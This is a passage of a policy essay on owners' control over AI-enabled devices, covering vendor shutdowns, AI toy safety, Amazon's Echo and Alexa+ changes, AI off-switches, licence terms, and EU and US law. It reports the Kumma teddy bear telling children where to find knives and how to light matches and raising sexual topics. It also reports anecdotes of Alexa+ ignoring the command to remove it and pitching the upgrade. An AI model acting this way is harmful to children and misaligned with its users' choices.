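A closure can also put old recordings at risk. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, Embodied could collect what a child said, whether the child hugged the robot, and its own interpretation of the child's development. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but under its terms, a sale of the company, which might have saved the robots, would have passed the children's data to the buyer.

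Finally, both closures showed owners that, although they could turn their devices off, they depended on the vendor to keep them working. That dependence gives a vendor leverage over its customers while it is still in business. A parent might accept a higher subscription price or a worse privacy policy to keep a child's companion working, just as the owner of an iLife vacuum might leave telemetry on for fear of losing the use of the machine.

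### Kumma, and the case for remote shutdown

In November 2025, the vendor's control over an AI toy benefited children. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, was made by the Singapore company FoloToy and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Murray and colleagues bought it and three other AI toys for testing. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light a match. It also discussed sexual topics at length and introduced some that the testers had not raised.

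Within days OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so it is unclear whether bears already in people's homes stopped talking.

Kumma was soon back on sale. AFP found the bear at the same price, now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy says it tightened the rules on what its toys may discuss and sent the new safeguards out through its cloud. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when US PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

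A parent acting alone could have ended the danger only in one home, by switching the bear off, taking it away or cutting its internet connection. The parent first had to know about the danger, and the worst conversations came up when adults deliberately tested the toy. Kumma had no parental controls, according to AI for Education's *AI Toys Pose Child Safety Risks*, so a parent could not block such conversations and keep the bear. Buyers could not have judged the risk in the shop either. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) complained that toy companies reveal too little about which models they use, how they tested the toys and what guardrails they have. A change on the server, by contrast, could protect children whose parents had never heard of the report.

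FoloToy says that users cannot modify its safeguards, which is reasonable for a talking toy because a child or older sibling should not be able to turn them off. But this leaves parents dependent on the company's judgement, which has already failed once. Outside testers found the problem, and FoloToy stresses that no regulator made it stop selling the bear.

Vendors can also easily get around being cut off by a model supplier, as FoloToy's move to Coze suggests. In March 2026 US PIRG reported on more than 20 toys that ran on models meant for adults. Da Costa writes in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that developers needed little more than an email address and a credit card to get access, and that the researchers built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes. Park (2026) argues in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* that AI companies should not leave child safety to toymakers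 the public knows nothing about.

Kumma also gives some reason to doubt the rescue of Moxie. A Moxie running OpenMoxie is a child's toy connected to a general-purpose OpenAI model, which is roughly what Kumma was. KidFilter ran on Embodied's servers, and DeSciL's list of components includes no replacement for it. Unlike Kumma's owners, the parent who sets up the robot can write its instructions and read the code, but no company is there to notice a bad conversation and fix the problem for everyone. For a family that can't supervise the robot closely, a Moxie with only its scripted activities would be safer than one that also has free conversation. Embodied could have built that version as a local mode, and FoloToy could have used the same design to turn off Kumma's chatbot without disabling the whole toy.

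## AI assistants added or changed by update, and the licence terms that allow it

FoloToy changed what its teddy bear would discuss by altering software on its servers, and most parents probably welcomed the change. A vendor can also use this power to remove a setting that some owners bought the device for. Amazon removed such a setting from its Echo smart speakers in March 2025.

### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

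An Echo waits for a wake word and passes what follows to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Most Echos send that audio to Amazon's servers. Three models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15) could process it on the device if the owner turned on a setting called Do Not Send Voice Recordings. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the setting worked only in the United States and only in English. Some audio still left the house with the setting on, and Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage* gives calls, messages and announcements as examples.

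On 14 March Amazon emailed the owners who used the setting to say it would end on 28 March. Any Echo still using it would switch automatically to Don't Save Recordings. Under that setting the speaker sends the audio to Amazon, which processes and then deletes it. The switch also turned off Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking, and erased any recordings Amazon had already saved.

Amazon said the generative AI features it was adding to Alexa needed the processing power of its cloud. Infopackets' *Alexa Recordings Will Go to Amazon* adds that the new AI system is too large to run on the device. That is a good reason why the new assistant, Alexa+, cannot work locally, but it does not explain why people who were content to set timers with the old one had to give up the local setting. Amazon's other reason was low demand. In a statement quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa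 From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the company said it was focusing on the privacy controls "that our customers use most". It said 0.03 per cent of customers used the withdrawn setting, a figure that is low partly because few customers could have turned it on.

The replacement setting is harder for an owner to check. Under the old setting, someone who monitored their home network, as Harishankar Narayanan did with his vacuum, could have seen roughly whether the speaker uploaded audio after each command, because speech takes up far more data than a line of text. But nobody outside Amazon can see whether the company deletes a recording from its servers. Jackson recalls that in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in penalties for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

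Owners could not keep giving spoken commands without the audio leaving their homes. Those who objected could turn off the microphone with a button, but this removes most of an Echo's usefulness, though the two Show models also have touchscreens. They could also unplug the device.

In 2026 Amazon began automatically upgrading members of Prime, its subscription scheme, to Alexa+. Members could not refuse beforehand, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, but could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that some Reddit users complained the assistant ignored this command, and a handful said it replied with the benefits of the upgrade. These are anecdotes, and the cause may just be bad speech recognition. Still, it is poor design to make the assistant interpret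 the command that removes it, when a switch in the settings menu would not depend on the AI understanding the request.

Going back to the old Alexa does not bring back the local setting.

### Off settings on phones, computers and browsers

Built-in assistants are also spreading on phones and computers, where owners' control over them varies a good deal. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools* and a guide from the American digital rights group EFF describe the settings in detail. Neither covers Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, added a page of AI controls to the desktop browser with version 148 in February 2026.

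| Product | One switch? | Does it stop the AI or hide it? | What updates do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple devices | Yes, for Apple Intelligence. Siri is separate and has no complete off switch. | Stops it, and can free a lot of storage | Recent updates turned it on by default. Some users report that it came back after they had turned it off. |
| Windows 11 | No | Uninstalling Copilot removes the app. Unpinning it only hides it. Word and Excel each need their own setting. | Microsoft has installed a Copilot app automatically on many PCs. |
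| Samsung phones | No, but one page lists the main tools | Each switch turns off one tool | No good evidence either way |
| Android phones with Gemini | No | Deleting the app removes it on some models. Turning off its activity history does not stop it. | No good evidence either way |
| Firefox on desktop | Yes | Blocks the browser's own AI features, though not AI on websites | Mozilla promises that the choice will last and will cover later features. |

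Apple Intelligence has a simple off switch, but it may not stay off after an update. In *Legal aspect of AI*, a thread on Apple's user forum, MCB679O (2026) complained that a privacy setting which resets itself after an update "isn't a setting, it's a pause". Two people replied that some updates, though not all, had turned Apple Intelligence back on. One of them said that after the update the phone showed a screen about Apple Intelligence with a single button, Continue, and the owner then had to go into the settings to turn it off again. These few posts can't establish how often this happens or on which versions.

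The same thread shows why people disagree about what an AI switch should cover. Another user pointed out that predictive text and face detection in photos have also relied on machine learning for many years. Apple's switch doesn't turn these features off. Most owners would probably want that, but anyone who expects the switch to stop all automated analysis of their photos will be wrong.

Consumer Reports found Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, easy to uninstall from Windows 11 Home. But on Windows 11 Pro, or on the newer machines that Microsoft calls Copilot+ PCs, removing it requires editing the system's configuration, which most people won't attempt. In autumn 2025, Microsoft also began installing a second app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on PCs outside the European Economic Area that had its Office programs.

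Google splits its AI controls across separate settings, which makes mistakes easy. An owner who turns off Gemini Apps Activity stops Google from keeping a long-term history of their conversations, but Gemini keeps working, and EFF notes that Google still stores each exchange for 72 hours. The AI tools in Google Docs have no off switch. In Gmail, the one setting that turns off all AI features also turns off the spelling and grammar checks, so an owner has to give up those checks to refuse the AI, even though Google can truthfully say that the choice exists.

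These switches matter for safety because assistants can now reach private material such as messages. Gemini can read and answer notifications from encrypted messaging apps if the owner allows it, and EFF could find no documentation of what Google collects in the process. EFF wants owners to be able to block the system's AI from individual apps, as they already can with location access. It also wants a mode that keeps the AI on the device. Samsung has such a mode, and Amazon removed a similar one. For a household that likes its assistant but doesn't want its data uploaded, this mode is more useful than an off switch.

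### What owners agree to

Amazon could withdraw the setting because Echo owners had accepted terms that allow it. Under the Alexa Terms of Use, Amazon may change, suspend or discontinue Alexa "at any time without notice". It may also change the terms by posting new ones on its website, and owners accept them by continuing to use Alexa. Its general Conditions of Use forbid customers to bypass its security or reverse engineer its software (take it apart to see how it works). An owner who did to an Echo what Narayanan did to his vacuum would breach those conditions.

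Other vendors rely on similar clauses to take back functions that never needed a server. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* describes two cases from 2025. The new owners of Futurehome, a bankrupt Norwegian company, told roughly 30,000 people who had already bought its home hubs to pay $117 a year or lose the hubs' local functions. Echelon, which makes exercise bikes, released an update that required an internet connection even for a manual workout.

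Vendors often make consent a condition of use. Under Apple's licence for the iPhone's software, people who don't agree to the terms may not use the device, though recent buyers can return it. Roku went further in 2024 by adding new terms for settling disputes to televisions and streaming sticks that people had owned for years. The terms appeared on the screen with one button, Agree, and the device was unusable until somebody pressed it. Owners could opt out of the arbitration clause only by posting a letter to Roku's lawyers within 30 days, and even then they had to press Agree before they could use the device again.

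Nintendo's American account agreement, revised in May 2025, has the best-known disabling clause. Under it, Nintendo may make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the customer modifies the software or bypasses its protections. In practice Nintendo has been more restrained. In June 2025 it banned Switch 2 consoles used with unauthorised game cartridges from its online services, but they could still play games offline. The clause covers much more than piracy, though, and could apply to someone who alters a console's software to repair it.

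Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually forbid customers to sue as a group. A speaker costs too little to justify an individual claim, so in most cases nobody brings one. But lawyers for Echo owners filed more than 75,000 separate arbitration demands against Amazon over Alexa's recordings, and Amazon's terms required it to pay the filing fees, which came to tens of millions of dollars. In 2021 Amazon dropped the clause and let customers go to court.

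### Which clauses hold in the United States

American courts will enforce terms on a screen if the person had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and clearly agreed. Pressing a button marked Agree beside a visible link normally meets this test. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms behind a link in tiny grey type. Terms packed inside the box can also bind the buyer. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court upheld a software licence that the buyer could read only after paying, because he could have returned the product for a refund.

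That reasoning applies much better to a new phone than to a television in its fourth year. When Roku changed its terms, owners could not return their devices for a refund. An owner could argue that an agreement made under those conditions was unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. Roku would reply that it let owners opt out, and courts have often accepted that argument.

Changes to terms are harder to enforce if the vendor only posts them. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had put a new contract on its website without telling a customer, and the court held that he had no duty to keep checking for one. Amazon might well lose if it relied only on the part of its Alexa terms that allows changes by posting, but its position is stronger because it emailed the Echo owners in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly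 or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms to use customers' data for AI.

The Supreme Court made arbitration clauses much harder to avoid in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) by stopping states from striking them down for banning class actions. But the clauses bind only people who agreed to them. In 2021 an appeals court held that children recorded by Alexa did not have to arbitrate just because their parents had accepted Amazon's terms. This matters for any device with a microphone or camera, since visitors and children rarely accept the terms.

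Courts have mostly enforced licence terms that ban reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), the court enforced a ban even though copyright law might have permitted the copying involved. In *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), another court enforced a similar ban against volunteers who had written their own server for Blizzard's games, which is uncomfortably close to what people did to revive the Humane AI Pin. The law is not uniform, because the court in an older case, *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), refused to enforce such a ban. Copyright law also prohibits breaking digital locks, whatever the contract allows.

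The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives some protection to owners who take a machine apart and report what they find. It voids standard contract terms that forbid customers to publish reviews or assessments of how a product performs, but it doesn't make the inspection itself lawful.

Courts have had few chances to rule on clauses like Nintendo's, but that does not protect owners. A vendor has to sue to enforce most contracts, but one that controls a console's software can disable the console first and leave the owner to decide whether it is worth a lawsuit. This means a clause that might not hold up in court works nearly as well as a valid one. A bill in Congress, the Power to the Players Act, addresses a related problem. According to TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026), it would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules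 so that buying a game means owning it. The bill covers games and would not help the owner of a speaker or a robot.

### Which clauses hold in the European Union

European law regulates the content of the terms as well as how the consumer agreed to them. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract remains in force if it can work without that term. Courts must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer has not raised the issue.

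The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, and several resemble terms in the licences above. The list includes terms that let a trader change the contract or a product's features without a valid reason stated in the contract, force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration, or bind them to conditions they had no real chance to read first. A court still has to judge each clause in context, so the list supports a strong argument against a clause but does not automatically ban it. As an exception, a trader may keep the right to change the terms of a contract with no end date if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. But if a robot works only on the vendor's servers, a consumer who leaves loses the use of it.

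Nintendo's European terms are milder than its American ones. In them, Nintendo states that unauthorised use may make a digital product, such as a game, unusable, but does not mention the console. Nintendo has not explained the difference, but a clause that let it destroy a customer's hardware on its own judgement would be an obvious one to challenge under the directive. A blanket ban on reverse engineering would be partly unenforceable, because EU software law voids terms that stop a lawful user from studying how a program behaves, or from decompiling it where that is necessary to make other software work with it.

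Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive deals with updates more directly. A trader may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The trader must explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable notice, and the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer loses that right if the trader lets them keep the old version, in working order, at no extra cost. The directive also applies to many services that people pay for with personal data instead of money.

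The Alexa+ upgrade fares fairly well under Article 19 so long as "exit Alexa+" works, because the owner can keep the old assistant. The withdrawal of the recordings setting fares worse, because Amazon gave two weeks' notice and offered no way to keep the old arrangement, and the loss was hardly minor for somebody who had bought the speaker for its privacy. Applying Article 19 to that withdrawal is hypothetical, since the setting never reached Europe. German consumer advocates have had some success against Amazon on similar facts. In December 2025 a Munich court ruled that the company had misled customers when it announced advertising on Prime Video as a change it was entitled to make alone.

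However, Article 19 does not cover software that is sold with a physical product and that the product needs to function. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that the software is part of the sale. This exclusion probably applies to Alexa on an Echo and the navigation software in a robot vacuum. The Sale of Goods Directive governs these products instead. It requires the seller to provide updates that keep the product as promised, but it has no equivalent of Article 19. An owner who loses a function would have to argue to the shop that sold the product, usually within two years, that it no longer matches the contract. Even where Article 19 applies, its remedy can be weak. An owner who ends a contract for a free assistant gets no refund and is left with a speaker that no longer responds.

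The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, comes nearest to giving people a right to remove an assistant. Article 6(3) requires the companies behind designated operating systems, including Android, iOS and Windows, to let people easily uninstall any app. They may refuse only if the app is essential to the system or device and no other company could technically offer it on its own. Copilot and Gemini are distributed as apps, and rivals can offer assistants, so the exception should not apply to them. A vendor could try to avoid the duty by building the AI into the operating system, leaving no separate app to delete. The Act's broad definition of an app would make that defence difficult, but nobody has yet tested the definition on an AI feature. The duty does not cover smart speakers. In 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon's marketplace and advertising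 business, but not Alexa.

So far the European Commission has used the Act to open phones to more assistants. Its decision of 16 July 2026, explained in *Alphabet specification proceedings*, gives rivals of Gemini the same access to 11 Android features that Gemini has. Google must provide most of this access by 1 August 2027. An owner will be able to pick a more private assistant and still start it by voice. The features also include the live feed from the microphone and camera, and control of other apps in the background, so more companies could hold those powers over a phone. Each needs the user's consent, and Google may require certification for five sensitive features. The decision does not oblige Google to provide one switch that turns the AI off.

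### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would deal with some of the remaining tricks. It would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

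Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it lists designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* (2026) sets out the list, which includes two items relevant to AI switches. A company could not keep asking people to change a choice they had already made, or make refusing or withdrawing disproportionately laborious. The procedure for removing Copilot from Windows 11 Pro might fit the second description.

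An update that turns Apple Intelligence back on is a harder case. If the phone shows only a Continue button, Apple has reversed the owner's choice without asking them to reconsider, and the owner has to turn the feature off again. A regulator would probably have to use the general ban on manipulation. A clarification in the proposal could help. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a company could break the rules by manipulating people who never buy anything.

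Article 17 would require an off switch only for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and some interactions with AI. It might cover a companion robot that pleads with a child not to leave, but it would not cover a writing assistant merely because the owner doesn't want it.

The Commission decided to leave even addictive features on until the user objects. It considered having them off by default but rejected that, partly to avoid disrupting business models, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred features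 that stay off until someone chooses them. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, defended the decision by saying that many adults like such features, for example streaks that reward daily exercise, and that the off option would have to be "very visible". It also reports a Green member of the European Parliament's fear that the result will be another cookie banner.

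The critics are right that few people change a default. The case for leaving a feature off until the owner asks for it is stronger for an assistant that can read messages and operate other apps than for autoplay, because a mistake can expose other people's messages as well as waste the owner's time.

The proposal would change less in the contracts. It covers contract fairness only where a practice also counts as a commercial practice, and it leaves the 1993 directive on unfair terms in place. Its design rules mostly concern how a company presents a choice, whereas Amazon removed a choice and told its customers so in plain language. An owner in that position would still have to rely on the law of unfair terms and, if the assistant counts as a separate service, on Article 19.

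## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: updates, support periods and the owner's settings

Owners who want security fixes for a device often have to accept everything else in the same update, such as an assistant they didn't ask for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires vendors to send security fixes separately from new features where that is technically feasible. It also sets a minimum period of security support and gives owners control over several settings. But the Act regulates cybersecurity rather than ownership, and the vendor still controls the device's software.

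The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The law firm Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), still expects national authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

### Devices and services the Act covers

The Act covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to another device or a network, including robot vacuums, smart speakers, talking toys and phone apps. It excludes cars and medical devices because they have their own security rules. It normally doesn't cover chatbots that people use only in a web browser either, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the guidance.

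A vendor's server counts as part of the product if the vendor is responsible for the design of its software and the device would lose a function without it. The Act's example is a cloud function that lets people control a home device remotely. Under the Act, DJI would therefore have to secure the Romo's servers, where the fault was, as well as the vacuum.

A language model that a vendor rents from another company is probably not part of the product, because the vendor did not design it. For a toy like Kumma, the Act would then cover FoloToy's own cloud software but not the OpenAI model that produced the answers. The Act also deals with intruders and security flaws, not bad advice, so a toy bear that tells a child where to find knives may still be secure.

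The Act lets vendors assess most products themselves but sets stricter checks for a list of "important" products, including home voice assistants, security cameras, baby monitors and connected toys that talk or film. Vendors of these products need an outside assessor unless they follow a recognised European standard or an equivalent scheme. In late July 2026 the EU had not yet recognised any such standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). More standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before vendors must comply, according to the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

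A robot vacuum is probably an ordinary product even if it carries a camera. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* classifies a product by its main function, which for a vacuum is cleaning. So robot vacuums like those that let strangers look into people's homes in the Ecovacs and DJI cases would get the lighter check.

### Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027

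The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A vendor that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared online platform. The vendor must also tell the affected users and explain how they can protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team may tell them instead.

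These reporting duties extend to devices sold years ago, and Addleshaw Goddard points out that they continue after a product's support has ended. A vendor may therefore have to report that attackers are breaking into an old vacuum, even if it no longer has to fix the vulnerability.

The reporting duties would probably not have forced SharkNinja or DJI to report what tokay0 and Sammy Azdoufal found. The Act's recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith research, unless someone has also used them maliciously. The 24-hour limit may also be hard to enforce. At launch, the reporting platform did not record when a vendor became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so the evidence has to come from the vendor's own files.

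Almost everything else applies from 11 December 2027. These duties cover each unit that a vendor first supplies in the EU from that date, even if the design is older. A device supplied earlier is exempt from them unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Owners of the vacuums and companion robots described so far will therefore gain little directly.

### What an owner gains

The Act requires devices to come with secure default settings and a way to reset them to their original state. The Hookii mowers, which all had the same login details, would have trouble meeting the requirement for secure defaults. A proper reset would also help second-hand buyers, such as those who bought Ecovacs vacuums that the previous owner could still access. Vendors must also prevent unauthorised access and let users permanently and easily remove their data and settings.

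Security updates must install automatically by default where that suits the product, and they must be free. The owner can postpone an update or turn automatic updates off, and the instructions must explain how. Most people will be safer leaving automatic updates on, but the choice matters to someone who has seen an update break a device and would rather wait a week.

Separating security updates from new features could matter more to people who dislike what vendors add. The recitals say that users should not have to install new functions to get the latest security updates. If vendors follow this, an owner could refuse a new AI assistant on a speaker and still receive its security updates.

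The Act makes a large exception for software, however. When a vendor releases a substantially changed version, it may stop fixing the older ones, provided users can move to the new version for free and without extra costs such as new hardware. The Commission's draft applies this exception to a phone's operating system. An owner who declines a new system because of its AI features could then lose security fixes, much as happens today.

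The limit on data collection may be one of the Act's most useful provisions. A device may process only data that is adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for its intended purpose. The rule covers technical as well as personal data, so it would apply to the logs and telemetry that Harishankar Narayanan saw leaving his iLife vacuum. It is weakened, however, because the vendor describes the intended purpose in its own manuals, advertising and technical files. A vendor could describe its vacuum as a cleaner that keeps improving by learning from customers' homes, and a regulator would then have to argue about how much data such a product needs.

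The Act also requires devices to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to functions, and lets the user opt out. Narayanan used a log of this kind to find the command that had apparently disabled his vacuum. The Act does not clearly give owners a right to read the log, although they may be able to request some of its contents under the Data Act.

Every vendor must name a contact for reports of security flaws, and cannot rely only on a chatbot to answer them. It must also have a policy for handling these reports, and fix flaws "without delay". These rules would have made it harder for Ecovacs to use the excuse that it had overlooked the emails from Giese and Luedtke. The Act only encourages member states to protect security researchers from prosecution and civil claims.

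Many of these requirements apply only where the vendor's own risk assessment shows they are relevant. A vendor that leaves one out must justify this in its technical file, which authorities, but not owners, can demand to see. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, consumer organisations will also be able to bring collective actions. An individual owner will mostly have to complain to a national authority and wait for it to act.

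### How long support must last

The vendor sets the support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. The vendor must consider what users reasonably expect, the product's type and purpose, and any EU law on the product's lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long its suppliers support the main components.

The support period must be at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time, in which case support must last for the expected period of use. The Act's example of a short-lived product is a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. The recitals name routers and operating systems as products that people often use for longer than five years and that need longer support. According to the Commission's draft, five years is a safeguard and not the default for every product.

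When a device is sold, the seller must show the month and year in which support ends. Where feasible, the device must also display a notice when that date arrives. If vendors in a product category keep choosing support periods that are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for the whole category.

If a vendor supplies a robot vacuum to a shop in March 2028, and the evidence shows that people keep such machines for seven years, support should run until March 2035. Under the draft guidance, the period starts when the vendor places the product on the market, so time on the shelf shortens the support a buyer gets. An owner who buys the vacuum in November 2028 gets six years and four months.

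If the evidence supported only five years, support would end in March 2033, and the same owner would get four years and four months. To end support in March 2032, the vendor would have to show that people are expected to use the vacuum for only four years. The Act requires vendors to keep each security update available for at least ten years, so a fix issued in February 2033 would have to stay available until February 2043. Somebody who resets an old vacuum in 2040 should still be able to install the last fixes, if the vendor still exists.

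Now suppose the vendor supplied an identical vacuum to the shop in November 2027 and a customer bought it in January 2028. The Act guarantees that customer no support period, because the vendor placed the machine on the market before the main rules applied. Customers who buy identical vacuums from the same shelf could therefore have different rights, so buyers in the first months of 2028 should look for the printed end date of the support period.

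The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, in force since April 2024, is narrower than the Cyber Resilience Act. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires vendors to publish a contact for reporting flaws and a minimum period for security updates. It does not set the length of that period, so a vendor can comply by publishing a very short one.

### Evidence on support periods

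Many American buyers cannot find out how long support will last. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined 184 connected products for a paper called *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*. On nearly 89 per cent of the product pages, manufacturers did not say how long software updates would continue. The staff then did basic internet searches and still found no clear answer for about two-thirds of the products. The survey measured what companies disclosed, so some that gave no support period may have been supporting their products for years. The staff warned that failing to disclose this information could break US warranty law, and that a company could be deceiving customers if it implied that a device would last longer than its support.

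Disclosure rules help only partly. *Missing, Present and Conflicting* (2026), a large study of update information in the EU market, found stated support periods ranging from one to eight years. EU rules already require this disclosure for smart televisions, and it was more common for them than for other devices, but still inconsistent. The study also found widespread contradictions between retailers, manufacturers and the EU's product database, with retailers often stating shorter periods than manufacturers did. The Cyber Resilience Act requires distributors to check that the manufacturer has provided an end date, which should help if the requirement is enforced.

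Support usually ends before people stop using a device, leaving millions of vulnerable devices in use, according to Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues in *Regulating Smart Device Support Periods* (2025). To explore what the Act's test of "reasonable user expectations" might mean in practice, they surveyed 993 people in five EU countries about how long they expect to use smart devices and what security they expect in that time. Regulators will need such evidence to challenge a vendor's support period.

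The test can be circular, though, because people who have seen their gadgets abandoned after three years may come to expect no better, and a vendor could cite those low expectations to justify short support. Data on how long devices actually stay in use would be a useful check on survey answers. The Act allows for this because expectations are only one of the factors a vendor must consider.

Unsupported devices are becoming riskier because people and AI systems are finding flaws faster. Clubic reported in "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

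The count covers all kinds of software, most of it unrelated to vacuums. But home devices share many components with other computers, such as Linux. When the developers of a shared component publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects. Unsupported devices don't receive the fix, so they remain vulnerable to a flaw that is now public.

### What the Act leaves out

The support period concerns security flaws. Nothing in the Act plainly obliges a vendor to keep cloud functions running after that period ends, or even to keep every function running until then. A device must protect its essential and basic functions, including after a security incident, and a regulator might use this rule against a vacuum that cannot clean when an attack takes down its vendor's servers. But the rule would not cover a vendor's decision to close its servers for good, so Neato's owners would still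 have lost their maps and no-go zones.

Security law can give a vendor a reason to close old servers, as Vorwerk said it did with Neato's. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act did not require the closure, because they had not begun to apply and do not cover older machines unless someone substantially modifies them. But once support ends for a machine the Act does cover, the vendor will be paying to secure a service it no longer has to provide, and closing that service will be the cheapest option.

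Owners have no right to the source code either. A recital states that vendors "should consider" releasing it when support ends, to the public or to another company that will keep fixing flaws. Recitals do not create duties by themselves, and this one allows the vendor to require the other company to keep the code secret. The vendor must also list the product's software components but doesn't have to publish the list. An owner who hears about a flaw in a common component may therefore not know whether the vacuum uses that component.

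The Act also does not help much when a vendor fails. A manufacturer that is about to shut down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Embodied gave its customers this notice when it closed Moxie. The Act does not require a vendor to set money aside to honour its support period.

Finally, the Act gives owners no right to install other software. This is probably the most serious omission for people who want to keep an old robot running, because with that right they could replace both the missing fixes and the missing server.

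### Protection against tampering and the owner's own changes

The easiest way for a vendor to protect a device's software is to make the device reject any program the vendor has not signed. The Act gives vendors reason to do this because it requires them to control access to the device, limit the ways an attacker could reach it, and sell it without known exploitable flaws. A vendor that complies should therefore close, before sale, the kinds of gap that let Narayanan into his vacuum and PenumbraOS onto the Humane AI Pin. This will keep out burglars and stalkers, but also owners who have relied on such gaps to revive or inspect their machines.

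However, the Act does not require vendors to lock out owners. It requires them to protect programs, commands and settings against any change "not authorised by the user", rather than by the manufacturer. On a natural reading, an owner who deliberately installs different firmware has authorised the change, so a device that permits this can still comply. The Act also requires the instructions to explain how changes to the product can affect the security of data, which would be odd if only the vendor could make changes.

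Vendors can reasonably reply that unlocking a device also lets other people install spyware on it, as it would have on Moxie. They may also fear blame for what the new software does, but this objection is weaker because the security requirements apply only if people install and maintain the product properly and use it in foreseeable ways. A vendor would therefore have a good defence if an owner's replacement firmware had caused the problem.

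An unlocking procedure that requires a button press on the device and erases its data would reduce the risk of spyware, and the mandatory reset would let a later owner restore the original software. But the Act neither forbids nor requires such a procedure, so vendors can keep their devices locked and cite security as the reason. Regulators could at least reject vendors' claims that EU law requires them to lock their devices.

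### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A change made after a product goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the vendor assessed it. The law then treats the product as new, and whoever puts it on the market must assess its security again.

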